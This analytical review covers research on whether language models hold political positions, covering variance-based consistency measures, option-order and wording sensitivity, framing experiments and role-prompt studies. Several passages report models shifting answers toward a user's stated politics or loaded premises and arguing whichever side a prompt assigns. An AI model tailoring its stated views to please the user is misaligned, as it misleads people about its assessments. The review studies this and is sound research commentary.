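Aldahoul and colleagues also measured each model's inconsistency with a single number. They scored every conservative answer +1 and every liberal answer −1, then took the variance of the 46 scores. The variance averaged 0.60 for the models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and was about 0.79 for the median voter. They concluded that the models were about as ideologically consistent as the most partisan American voters.

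The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion than the one Aldahoul and colleagues drew. Variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Since +1 and −1 both square to 1, the average of the squares is always 1. So if *m* is a respondent's average score,

variance = 1 − *m*²

If a share *p* of the answers is on the respondent's less common side, the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*). A variance of 0.60 therefore means that roughly 18 per cent of the answers are on that side, or about eight answers on a 46-question survey. The paper's figures for a tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B fit the formula, with 17 per cent of its answers conservative and a variance of 0.57.

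The variance therefore measures how lopsided a set of answers is, not whether related answers fit together. Suppose two respondents each give eight conservative answers and 38 liberal ones. The first gives all eight conservative answers on policing, while the second gives one each on policing, abortion, climate and five other issues, with no discernible pattern. Both have a variance of 0.57, even though the first has a recognisable set of views and the second may be guessing.

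Someone exactly in the middle of a left-right line could split their answers evenly in a perfectly predictable pattern. Their variance would still be 1, the highest possible, so they would count as completely inconsistent.

The paper finds that the models are strongly liberal compared with voters and that they are as consistent as strong partisans. The second finding mostly restates the first, because in a group that leans left, the variance falls as the average moves left. Aldahoul and colleagues used a second measure of inconsistency, based on how precisely a statistical model could locate each respondent on the scale. They acknowledge that this measure depends on where on the scale the questions are most informative, so it too partly reflects distance from the centre.

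Converting the variances into shares helps explain why the models look moderate on congressional bills and partisan in the survey. Aldahoul and colleagues coded bills and court cases slightly differently. They recorded whether a model voted with most Republicans or most Democrats, and whether a legislator or justice voted with their own side.

| Setting | Respondent | Variance | Answers on the less common side |
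|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Models (average) | 0.60 | 18% |
| Survey | Strong partisans (average) | 0.61 | 19% |
| Survey | Median voter | 0.79 | 27% |
| Bills | Models (median) | 0.66 | 21% |
| Bills | Members of Congress (median) | 0.19 | 5% |
| Court cases | Models (median) | 0.99 | 45% |
| Court cases | Justices (median) | 0.30 | 8% |

The typical model sided with one party on about four in five bills, making it almost as lopsided as it was in the survey. Strong partisans among voters give their side's answer about that often, but legislators vote with their party about 95 per cent of the time, so a model with the same rate looks independent beside them. The models may therefore seem moderate in this comparison partly because members of Congress are unusually loyal to their parties. The figure for bills is approximate because the coding is ambiguous when most members of both parties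 voted the same way.

On court cases, by contrast, the typical model's votes split almost evenly between the two sides. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that models' votes scatter when the text of a bill or case doesn't make clear which side is conservative. They describe the votes on both bills and cases as split about 50/50, but the formula gives a roughly even split only for cases.

### Do the positions offset one another?

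Aldahoul and colleagues write in their abstract that the models' moderate overall position comes from partisan positions that offset each other, "much like moderate voters", but the survey results don't support this as a description of the typical model. Every model in the voter comparison was on the Democratic side. Half of all the issue positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only 3 per cent were to the right of the average strong Republican, far too few to balance them. The paper's main text likens the models to strong partisans, which fits the data better.

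A few models fit the abstract's description. Averaged over the eight topics in the 2022 survey, Phi 3.5 MoE scores 0.28 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.34, close to the median voter's average of about 0.30. But Phi 3.5 MoE is strongly liberal on climate and strongly conservative on policing, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet is liberal on health care and conservative on guns. Mistral Large, by contrast, averages −0.04, and its answers resemble a strong Democrat's with one large exception.

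Whether the positions amount to an ideology depends on constraint, the degree to which positions on one issue predict positions on others. The averages and variances don't measure this. If models differed mainly in how far left they were, one that was further right on policing would also tend to be further right on immigration. As a rough check, the correlations below use the published 2022 scores of 37 models on the four issues where at least one model was to the right of the average strong Republican. They leave out GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B, whose scores are extreme enough to distort the results.

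| | Immigration | Abortion | Gun control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.14 |
| Immigration | | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Abortion | | | −0.14 |

Five of the six correlations are too close to zero to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. Knowing that a model is relatively conservative on policing barely helps predict whether it is relatively conservative on immigration, abortion or guns. Adding the two missing models changes little, although it makes policing's correlations with immigration and abortion somewhat more negative.

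American voters' answers show more structure than the models' do. A single component explained 32 per cent of the variation in the 46 survey answers, about what one would expect if every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.3. The comparison slightly understates the structure in the models' answers, because nearly all the models score in the left half of the scale, and correlations shrink when respondents resemble one another. The coarse issue scores will also have lowered the models' figures.

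These results are compatible with a common left-wing lean. "Liberal" would be a very good guess for a new model's answer on health care or government spending, but a much weaker guess on guns, policing, immigration or abortion.

The one sizeable correlation, between immigration and abortion, depends on four models. Falcon 3, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two versions of Llama 3.1 are nearly as conservative as the average strong Republican on immigration and well to the right of the median voter on abortion. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.52 to about 0.27.

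## The case that the answers reflect the question rather than a position

Some researchers doubt that a model has a stance on, say, immigration before anyone asks about it, which both the left-liberal view and the issue-by-issue view assume. If a model supports a policy when "agree" is the first option and opposes it when "disagree" is first, its answer depends on the order of the options. A researcher could still average such answers into a left-right score, but the score would reflect the questionnaire's design rather than a position the model holds.

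Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made this case in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that most of the earlier Political Compass studies they reviewed had forced models to pick one of the test's listed answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and their answers also changed depending on how they were forced and how the statements were paraphrased. The answers changed again when models could respond in open-ended text, as they would in an ordinary conversation.

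A change of side after a paraphrase is harder to reconcile with a real position than a gap between forced and unforced answers. A person who says "it depends" may still lean one way when pressed, whereas a paraphrase leaves the question unchanged. But the models in that paper are now several generations old, and Moore and colleagues found that somewhat newer large models were about as consistent as people across rewordings.

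### The same choice in both orders

A model that had only learned which answers sound progressive could look consistent on most political quizzes. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) therefore uses issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and sex work. Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still runs its own. New Zealand has legalised and regulated sex work, while Sweden criminalises paying for it.

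Each question offers two policies and a five-point scale running from support for one to support for the other. A model can't support both at once, but it can declare indifference by choosing the midpoint. Neither policy naturally comes first, so Nikolaev presents them in both orders. Suppose the choice is between keeping nuclear power and phasing it out, with 1 meaning strong support for whichever policy comes first and 5 strong support for whichever comes second. These are three possible pairs of answers:

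| "Keep" listed first | "Keep" listed second | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | A stance: mild support for nuclear power both times |
| 3 | 3 | Indifference |
| 4 | 4 | Inconsistency: mild support for whatever comes second |

A researcher who used only one order would conclude that the third model has a mild stance. Averaging the results from both orders would place it exactly in the middle, alongside the indifferent model, so the researcher would have to look at the answers for each order separately to tell the two models apart.

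Nikolaev reports that models of all sizes rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent. Random answers would produce the same two results. A model choosing among the five points at random would support the same policy in both orders 32 per cent of the time and switch policies another 32 per cent. It would be neutral both times in only 4 per cent of cases and neutral once in the rest.

But on the issues where the models did take stances, they agreed with one another much more often than the 50% expected by chance. They seem to have real stances on some of these issues and to be responding to the question's format on others. Since the issues don't follow the usual left-right divide, a model's average political score would do little to show which issues it has real stances on.

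### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If a model's answers to a fixed prompt vary at random, a researcher can ask many times and take the average. But if the prompt itself pushes the model in one direction, repeating it will only make the researcher more confident in a misleading number.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separate these effects with a standard formula:

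total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between prompts' averages

Asking the same prompt ten times and averaging the scores divides the first part by ten, but only using different prompts can reduce the second.

Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the Political Compass's unpublished scoring rule to find out how random answers would score. They submitted 372 sets of random answers to its website and fitted a formula to the resulting scores. Random answers typically land about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Averaging the scores from ten attempts reduces those distances to about 0.6 and 0.4.

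Random guessing therefore can't explain even Granite 3.3's modest economic lean of 1.9 points in Sakhawat and colleagues' ten-attempt averages.

A fixed answering habit is a more serious problem, because repeating the test gives the same result each time. Debevc and colleagues calculate that always choosing the first option, "strongly disagree", gives a score of zero on economics but 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. Reversing the order of the options cancels this effect, because the first option is then "strongly agree". It doesn't correct for a model that agrees with every statement, wherever "agree" appears in the list. To detect that, researchers have to reverse the meaning of the statements, as Ceron and colleagues did.

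The calculation also suggests that social scores deserve more distrust than economic ones, because they are more vulnerable to a habit of always choosing one end of the scale. That habit leaves the economic score at zero, so it can't by itself explain why so many models score as economically left-wing.

Debevc and colleagues then tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of instructions, option orders, answer labels and other features. To avoid the randomness of individual replies, they read the probabilities each model assigned to the four answers. Instruction wording and answer format both significantly affected the scores. Asking a model to write a free-text answer before choosing an option also shifted its score. One run of the quiz is therefore a poor guide to a model's position.

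Most of the models still leaned towards the libertarian left after the researchers averaged over all these variations. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored exactly as a program that ignored the statements would, so its place near the centre is not evidence of moderate views.

Language also significantly affected the models' answers across the 14 languages in the study. Debevc and colleagues interpret the differences as drift in a shared set of answers, not as evidence that a model reasons from a different culture in each language. The effect may be larger on disputes between countries. Alali and colleagues used several methods, including counter-arguments and reversed questions, to try to change models' stances on mostly international issues, and found that changing the language was the most effective.

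### Loaded words and slanted premises

People who disagree about politics often use different words for the same thing, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". If a model's answer shifts towards the side whose terms the user chose, people on each side will get different answers to much the same question.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, use the term ideological mimicry for answers that reflect the question rather than a position. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment, they changed only the loaded terms in a question. In another, they built in an assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The models answered by multiple choice and in free text, and three of the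 ten also scored the free-text answers for stance.

Models' answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale when questions used one political side's terms rather than the other's. The gap was 1.14 points when questions used one side's premises rather than the other's. Every model moved in the expected direction in both formats, whereas random sensitivity to wording would have moved some in the opposite direction.

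The size of a shift doesn't reveal whether the model changed sides. If 3 is the midpoint, a model that moves from 4.6 to 3.9 has become less enthusiastic about the same policy, while one that moves from 3.3 to 2.6 has gone from support to opposition. Both have moved 0.7 points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore also counted how often changing the terms reversed the side a model took:

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average of both |
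|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Loaded terms did not turn support into opposition for most pairs of questions. Reversals were much less common in free text, although the rate there for open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, ranges from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on which model scores the answers. The rate for closed models was low overall, but GPT-6 Luna reversed its multiple-choice answers in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

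Premises, by contrast, had a larger effect in free text than in multiple choice for eight of the ten models, reaching 2.21 points for Mistral Large. This matters more for ordinary use because people usually ask chat models for prose and often include assumptions in their questions.

Some of this movement may be reasonable. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" describe the same people but draw attention to different facts, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the terms aren't strictly equivalent. The premise results are even harder to interpret. A model could agree both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy without contradicting itself, but the scoring would record those answers as leaning in opposite directions.

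Information about the user had a similar effect, even when the question stayed the same. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Averaging a model's answers to questions slanted each way would recover its own position only if the two slants had equal effects, and they didn't. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording from what was broadly the liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording from the other side moved them by only 0.23 in the opposite direction. The average would therefore be about a quarter of a point on the liberal side of the neutral answer. Arguments that match a model's existing lean may move its answers more, but the experiment can't establish that.

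### Explaining both sides on request

Some prompts go further and assume the model holds a particular belief. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of such prompts, drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial stage of economic development. A model with a firm view should defend the same view in both replies.

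Another model judges how far the two replies agree, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. The benchmark converts the average into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 25 × (average + 2)

The Claude models from 2024 and 2025 mostly scored in the high sixties, including 68 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o scored 25. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 19, which corresponds to an average of about −1.2 on the judge's scale. Both GPT models usually argued for whichever side the prompt assigned.

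The gap is probably wider than it looks. When Gupta and colleagues gave the judge pairs written to agree completely, it scored them only 82, while human readers scored similar pairs 99. A 68 from the judge is therefore closer to full consistency than it seems.

Refusals complicate the comparison because a model that refuses both prompts gets full marks. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but their published rates suggest that refusals play a smaller role in Claude's lead. Leaving out every pair with a refusal would give Claude 3.5 Haiku a score of about 71 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 69. Neutral replies also count as consistent, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model defended one side.

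A low score is weak evidence that a model has no position, because "Explain why you believe" can reasonably be read as a request to write a persuasive case. The same GPT model might give a consistent answer if asked directly whether sweatshops do more harm than good. The test does show that a model's position on a neutral question can be a poor guide to what it will write when a prompt assumes the opposite. Only about a quarter of the benchmark's issues are about party politics, and others are about topics such as the quality of film remasters.

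### Which stances hold

If answers merely reflected the question, a strong argument against a model's first answer should usually change it. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested this with 12 mostly small, older models and 19 economic statements from the Political Compass. The models first responded to each statement in their own words. They then saw it again with a supporting argument, and a third time in negated form with an argument against it. Kabir and colleagues called a stance stable if the model kept it throughout.

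With one set of arguments, the left-leaning models took the same side in all three replies on 48 per cent of topics, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss had decided each reply. They changed sides at least once on about half the topics.

Some of the paper's other figures look more impressive because they rest on a lenient standard. Across three sets of arguments, the models were "stability-faithful" on between 47 and 89 per cent of topics. A topic qualified if the model had a stable stance on one side at least once and never had one on the other. Each set started from the same first answer, so holding a stance against one set of the three was nearly enough to qualify. A model that chose every later reply by coin toss would qualify on 58 per cent of topics.

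The paper's highest figure, 95 per cent, is for Llama 2 13B. It comes from a separate test that added left-wing and right-wing role prompts, and it too is the share of topics on which the model never firmly defended opposite sides. It does not measure how often the model's stances survived counter-arguments.

Retraining provides better evidence that the stable stances are real. Kabir and colleagues trained three left-leaning models on right-wing answers and repeated the test. Unstable left-wing stances became stable right-wing ones about 58 per cent of the time, while stable left-wing stances did so much less often. If stability were only an accident of the arguments chosen, it shouldn't have predicted how the models responded to new training.

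A test on a broader set of issues had similar results. Alali and colleagues tested nine models on 24 issues, and the stance stayed the same under every prompting method in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55 per cent). Grok 3 mini changed its stance on only 5 issues, while Mistral 7B did so on 19. Some of the stable answers are unsurprising, since one question asked whether women should have the same rights as men.

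One response to unstable answers is to set them aside. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) show models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, they ask for the model's stance in five multiple-choice formats and have it write a reply and a comment. They compare the multiple-choice answers with the written responses only if at least four of the five agree and none takes the opposite side. They discard cases where the formats conflict. This is a good way to find stances that don't depend on the format, but the remaining answers will look more coherent than the model's answers do in use.

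Röttger has since worked on a test that keeps all the answers and varies the prompts instead. *IssueBench* (2025) inserts each of 212 issues into the same 1,000 templates for realistic writing requests. It treats a stance on an issue as the model's default if at least half the responses share it. All the tested models had a default on at least 70 per cent of issues, which would be unlikely if the wording of the request determined the answer. GPT-4o mini had a default on 180 of the 212 issues.

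On 111 of those issues, the default was consistently for or against. On most of the others, which tended to be politically contested, GPT-4o mini usually wrote something neutral or ambivalent. Neutrality can also depend on the prompt. *MillStone* (2025) identified 19 issues on which Claude Opus 4 often wouldn't take a side, but the model nearly always took one when the prompt included balanced arguments.

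## The case that a model has a range of positions, set by its role prompt

Rewording a question usually shifts a chat model's answer slightly without reversing it, but assigning the model a role can move its answers across most of the political spectrum. Some researchers therefore doubt that a single position describes a model. They think a model has a range of positions, that a role prompt selects one of them, and that the answers it gives without a role prompt are those of its default persona.

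### An improviser without a script

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known version of this idea. It starts with how a developer can turn a base model into a chat program. Before the user's first message, the developer adds a short text that describes a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant. The base model then answers as the assistant, because the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next.

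Only that opening text and the conversation so far define the character. Each new message can add to the character or change it, so a user can steer the model into a role its designers never intended. The novels, biographies and interviews in the training text give it a huge range of roles to draw on. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a role in advance.

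Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chat model that someone asks to think of an object doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit the earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the player has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. (A model that writes hidden notes before replying could record its choice, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge.)

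Political answers might work the same way. A model playing a retired farmer has no stored opinion on nuclear power for that farmer. Many farmers would fit the description, and each answer rules some of them out. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) repeats the point that a chat model doesn't play one well-defined character fixed at the start of a conversation.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the base model has no authentic voice underneath its characters, and that a chat program is "role-play all the way down". But they were writing about models before instruction tuning, so their account may not hold for the default persona of a commercial assistant, which is heavily tuned. Researchers can more easily measure how far a role prompt can shift the positions such an assistant takes.

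### Two hundred thousand biographies

In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) had four small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, impersonate 200,000 invented people. Each model answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass as each person, giving 12.4 million answers per model. The people's biographies came from PersonaHub, a public collection generated by language models. Most are a sentence or two long and describe someone such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian of Turkish journalism.

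With all four models, most of the imaginary people landed in the libertarian-left quadrant, though their average position differed from the one each model took without a biography. A biography without a political label can therefore change a model's answers, but even a very varied set of biographies doesn't spread the model's positions evenly over the map.

A larger study by the same group, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, extended the test to seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters and collected more than 260 million answers. The cluster on the libertarian left appeared again, and a second collection of 20,000 American biographies gave a similar result. Larger models covered more of the map:

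| Model | Share of the map covered | Average distance from the centre of the model's own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35% | 1.52 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 49% | 1.45 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14% | 0.76 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 37% | 1.28 points |

The two measures give different results for Llama. The larger version takes positions that the smaller one never does, yet its typical biography is slightly closer to the centre of the cluster. Its extra coverage probably comes from a few unusual biographies. In both families, an ordinary biography ends up within a point or two of the model's average on a 20-point scale, so the outlying biographies account for most of the range.

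Answers also varied with the subject of the biography. When Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the biographies into 15 themes, business biographies tended to produce answers further right on economics, and history biographies produced answers further left. Political biographies appeared disproportionately often near the edges in both directions. Most of the difference came from a few statements, especially economic statements about issues such as regulating corporations and selling drinking water. Some biographies contain obvious clues to political views, such as a history student's interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a person's job.

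Both studies then added an explicit label, "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian", to every biography. In the larger study, the right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction. It moved the three largest about 5 points right and 7 points towards the authoritarian end. The left-libertarian label moved those three only 1 to 2 points left and about 2 towards the libertarian end.

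Small models responded erratically to "left-libertarian". Three of the four moved right on economics, and the small Qwen model moved further right under this label (2.8 points) than under "right-authoritarian" (1.6). One possible reason is that "libertarian" on its own often means someone who favours free markets, and a small model may react to that word more than to "left".

The results for small models also don't replicate well. The left-libertarian label moved Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B about 2 points to the left in the 2024 study, but about 1 point to the right in the 2025 study. Bernardelle and colleagues cleaned up the text of the biographies for the second study, but that shouldn't reverse the label's effect if a model consistently associates the label with the same views.

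### Seven commercial models, thirteen conditions

Bućan and colleagues wrote fuller role prompts and tested them in May 2026 on seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.6 Max Preview. Each prompt was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that addressed the model directly ("You believe...") and replaced the default system prompt. The prompts pushed the models towards the economic left, the economic right, social libertarianism or social authoritarianism, each at three strengths. The strongest left-wing prompt describes all wealth as theft and collective ownership as the only moral basis for production.

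Adding a baseline with no assigned role made 13 conditions. Each of the seven models answered a 70-item quiz ten times in each condition, which gives 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers. The 8Values-type quiz has five options per item, including a neutral one, and is scored from 0 to 100. On the economic axis, 100 is fully left and 0 is fully right. On the society axis, 100 is fully progressive and 0 is fully traditional.

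Displacement is the distance between a model's score under a role prompt and its score without one. With an economic score *E* and a society score *S*, each averaged over the ten repeats, it is the straight-line distance on the map:

displacement = √((*E*<sub>role</sub> − *E*<sub>default</sub>)² + (*S*<sub>role</sub> − *S*<sub>default</sub>)²)

Suppose a model scores 60 on economics and 70 on society by default, but 20 and 40 under a role prompt. It has moved 40 points on one axis and 30 on the other, so its displacement, the straight-line distance between the two positions, is 50. Averaging the displacements over the twelve roles gives one figure for each model.

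Those averages ran from 24.0 points for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi K2, although the margins of error overlap too much for a firm ranking. Prompt length doesn't explain the movement. When Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek a 228-word role with no political content, it moved 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 under the four most extreme political roles.

Many of the answers that moved had started out neutral. Without a role, the models chose the neutral option 38 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 6.4 per cent for Gemini to 81.6 per cent for Qwen. The average fell to 1.9 per cent under the most extreme left-wing prompt and to below 1 per cent under the extreme libertarian and authoritarian prompts.

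Displacement doesn't distinguish between a model that takes a side for the first time and one that switches sides. Moving from neutral to "strongly agree" and moving from "agree" to "disagree" both count as two steps. Qwen's average displacement of 33.3 was almost the highest of the seven, but it had taken no side on about four answers in five, so its roles mostly gave it positions where it had none. Gemini had taken a side on nearly everything, so a role prompt that moved it to the opposite end of the scale had to reverse answers it had already given.

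The seven models also tended to move on the same questions. Bućan and colleagues ranked the 70 items by how far each model's answer shifted, then compared the rankings for each pair of models. Under the most extreme authoritarian prompt, the correlation averaged 0.79. Across all four directions, it was between 0.34 and 0.46 for the mildest prompts and between 0.66 and 0.81 for the strongest. Models from seven companies seem to associate similar beliefs with each kind of hardliner. They may have learned these associations from much the same text, though their answers alone can't show where the associations came from.

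This looks much like the constraint that Converse was trying to measure. Given one part of an outlook, the models supply the rest. Bućan and colleagues saw this most clearly in a follow-up test with roles that specified an economic position and a view of state power but never mentioned social questions. The society scores still moved by between 32 and 62 points from one role to another, and the right-wing authoritarian role put every model on the traditional side. A model whose default answers on guns and abortion are barely related may therefore give coherent answers when assigned a role.

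### Why the model explains almost everything, or almost nothing

Role prompts explained 88 per cent of the variance in economic scores and 93 per cent in society scores, while the identity of the model explained 2.5 and 0.7 per cent. Sakhawat and colleagues assigned no roles and instead varied the sentence introducing each statement. They found that the model's identity explained more than 90 per cent of the variance on most axes. The same pair of models could produce both results, because the two studies varied different parts of the prompt.

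Suppose that Model B always scores ten points higher than Model A:

| What the researcher varies | Model A's scores | Model B's scores | Variance explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings | 19, 21 | 29, 31 | 96% |
| Two role prompts | 10, 90 | 20, 100 | 1.5% |

With the two wordings, the four scores average 25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 104. If each score is replaced by its own model's average, 20 or 30, the total is 100, so the difference between the models accounts for 100/104, or 96 per cent, of the variation. With the two role prompts, the scores average 55 and the squared distances add up to 6,500. The ten-point gap between the models still contributes 100, which is now 1.5 per cent of the total.

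The gap between the models hasn't changed. A share of variance depends on the conditions in an experiment as much as on the models. Bućan and colleagues concede that the share for role prompts is large partly because they wrote the prompts to span the map. They argue that the small share for models is a real finding, since a model that kept the same position in every role would have raised it. That is fair, and every model did move, but the example shows that widely spaced roles lower the models' share even when the models differ by as much as before.

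They also write that a model's default position captures under 3 per cent of the variance that matters in deployment. That would be true if people used all 13 conditions equally often, which seems unlikely. Suppose Models A and B each vary by one point around their own averages in ordinary conversations, and by 40 points in either direction under an extreme role. If one conversation in 50 uses such a role, the choice of model accounts for about 43 per cent of the variance. The default position matters to anyone choosing an assistant to use without a political role.

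About 8 per cent of the variance in economic scores and 5 per cent in society scores came from particular models reacting differently to particular roles. Overall differences between models accounted for smaller shares, so in this experiment the models differed more in how they responded to roles than in their average position.

### Why models seem to move more easily to the right

At full strength, the right-wing economic prompt moved the models much further than the left-wing one. Bućan and colleagues compared this with proximity, the distance between a model's final position and the end of the scale that the prompt was meant to move it toward. A lower figure means that the model got closer.

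| Most extreme prompt | Displacement from default | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

On economics, the left-wing prompt moved the models less than the right-wing prompt did but brought them closer to its target, because six of the seven started on the economic left (Grok 4.3, at 45.8, started just right of the midpoint). For example, a model that starts at 60 and can get within 8 points of either end will move 32 points to the left or 52 to the right. It follows both prompts equally well, but if a study reported only displacement, the model would seem easier to push rightwards.

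Some of the difference in Bernardelle and colleagues' studies probably has the same cause, since their models also started on the libertarian left.

The starting point doesn't explain the social results, however. All seven models start on the progressive side, so they had less distance to move under the libertarian prompt, yet they ended up further from its target. The choice of target is part of the problem, because the table uses the axis from tradition to progress, and someone who wants a small state need not be as progressive as possible.

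The quiz has a separate axis for state power, which suits the authoritarian and libertarian prompts better. The models started at about 56 on this axis, where 100 means maximum liberty. The authoritarian prompt moved them down to about 6, roughly 90 per cent of the available distance, and the libertarian prompt moved them up to about 85, about two-thirds of the distance available in that direction. As Bućan and colleagues stress, every prompt moved the models in the intended direction, but the authoritarian one moved them further than the libertarian one.

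### Places a role prompt doesn't reach

A model that could play any role could combine any economic position with any social one. Bućan and colleagues tested this with four roles that each specified both positions, running each role five times. The "Faithful Distributist" was economically left and socially traditional, and the "Open-Market Modernist" was economically right and socially progressive. The other two roles combined left with progressive and right with traditional, as parties in many Western countries do.

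Every model got closer to the familiar combinations than to the unfamiliar ones, by 6 to 13 points. GPT-5, for example, ended an average of 32 points from the two familiar corners of the map and 45 from the other two. Some of this gap may come from the quiz, because a single item can count towards more than one axis. Even a real traditionalist socialist might not reach the traditionalist socialist corner.

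Joining a model's four end points gives a shape whose area indicates how much of the map the model reached. The areas ranged from 11 per cent of the map for DeepSeek to 33 per cent for Grok. These percentages exaggerate how far the models fell short, because a model that fell 25 points short on both axes at every corner would still cover only 25 per cent. But Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each covered between 10 and 13 per cent, and answered these mixed roles from fairly near their default positions.

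A more extreme role prompt doesn't always push a model's answers further in that direction. On the economic axis, five of the seven models were less left-wing under the most extreme left-wing prompt than under the middle-strength one. Neutral answers don't explain this, because they had almost disappeared under the most extreme prompt. Bućan and colleagues suggest that the models may have hit a limit learned in training, but they leave open whether the prompts or the quiz caused the result. The quiz is a plausible cause, because a revolutionary who wants to abolish private ownership might reject a mild reform that an ordinary left-winger supports, and the scoring would count that as a move to the right.

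Debevc and colleagues looked for similar gaps in their Gemma and Qwen models, using a centrist role and one for each quadrant of the Political Compass. The larger models separated the roles clearly. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on economics by default, +6.9 in a laissez-faire role and −7.4 in a Marxist one. Longer role descriptions moved the larger models further from the center than short labels did, but made no difference to the smaller models. The roles usually kept the same relative positions when the language changed.

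The authoritarian left was the hardest quadrant for the models to reach. For each statement, Debevc and colleagues checked whether the model's most probable answer moved its score towards the assigned quadrant, which would happen half the time by chance. The smallest model did no better than chance under any role. Among the other models, 74 per cent of the economic answers under the authoritarian-left role moved left, but only 48 per cent of the social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, which is no better than chance.

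Refusals were too rare to explain this result. In a version of the test where the models wrote out their reasons first, a search found refusals in fewer than one in a thousand of the social answers under the authoritarian-left role. Some of the reasons suggest that the quiz's scoring is a cause. Playing this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The Political Compass counts that answer as libertarian, although an actual authoritarian socialist might well give it.

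The gap that Debevc and colleagues found may come partly from the questionnaire, and results from commercial models support this reading. Bućan and colleagues wrote an authoritarian-left role, the "Vanguard Collectivist", and scored it on an axis that covers only state power. GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen reached the authoritarian-left quadrant, while all seven models tested stayed progressive on the society axis. The social axis of the Political Compass combines state power and culture, so authoritarian answers about the state and progressive answers about culture would pull its score in opposite directions.

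The centrist role was limited in a different way, as it mostly made the model's answers milder without changing which side they took. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist, the share of economic statements on which it chose a "strongly" option fell from 61 to 21 per cent, but it still leaned left on 64 per cent of the statements, compared with 71 per cent by default.

### Playing real people

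Invented hardliners are easy to tell apart, so tests that use them may overstate a model's range. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) instead used profiles of real adults (1,991 from Chile, 843 from France and 434 from Brazil). Each person had repeatedly chosen between two policy proposals. The researchers gave open models from three families the same pairs of proposals and had them choose while playing that person. They then used the choices to place people and proposals on a map.

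In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions varied much less than those of the real people they were based on, with 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the variance. In Chile, the models picked the same proposal as the real person 51 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Qwen3-32B's choices did reflect the political label. When profiles included the person's own left-right rating, a statistical test could use the model's choices and basic demographic details to distinguish left from right with 92.5 per cent accuracy. With the real people's choices, the accuracy was 67.4 per cent. Individual Chileans agree with their own side on some questions and not on others, but the model made them reliable partisans. Without the rating in the profile, the test did worse than always guessing the more common side.

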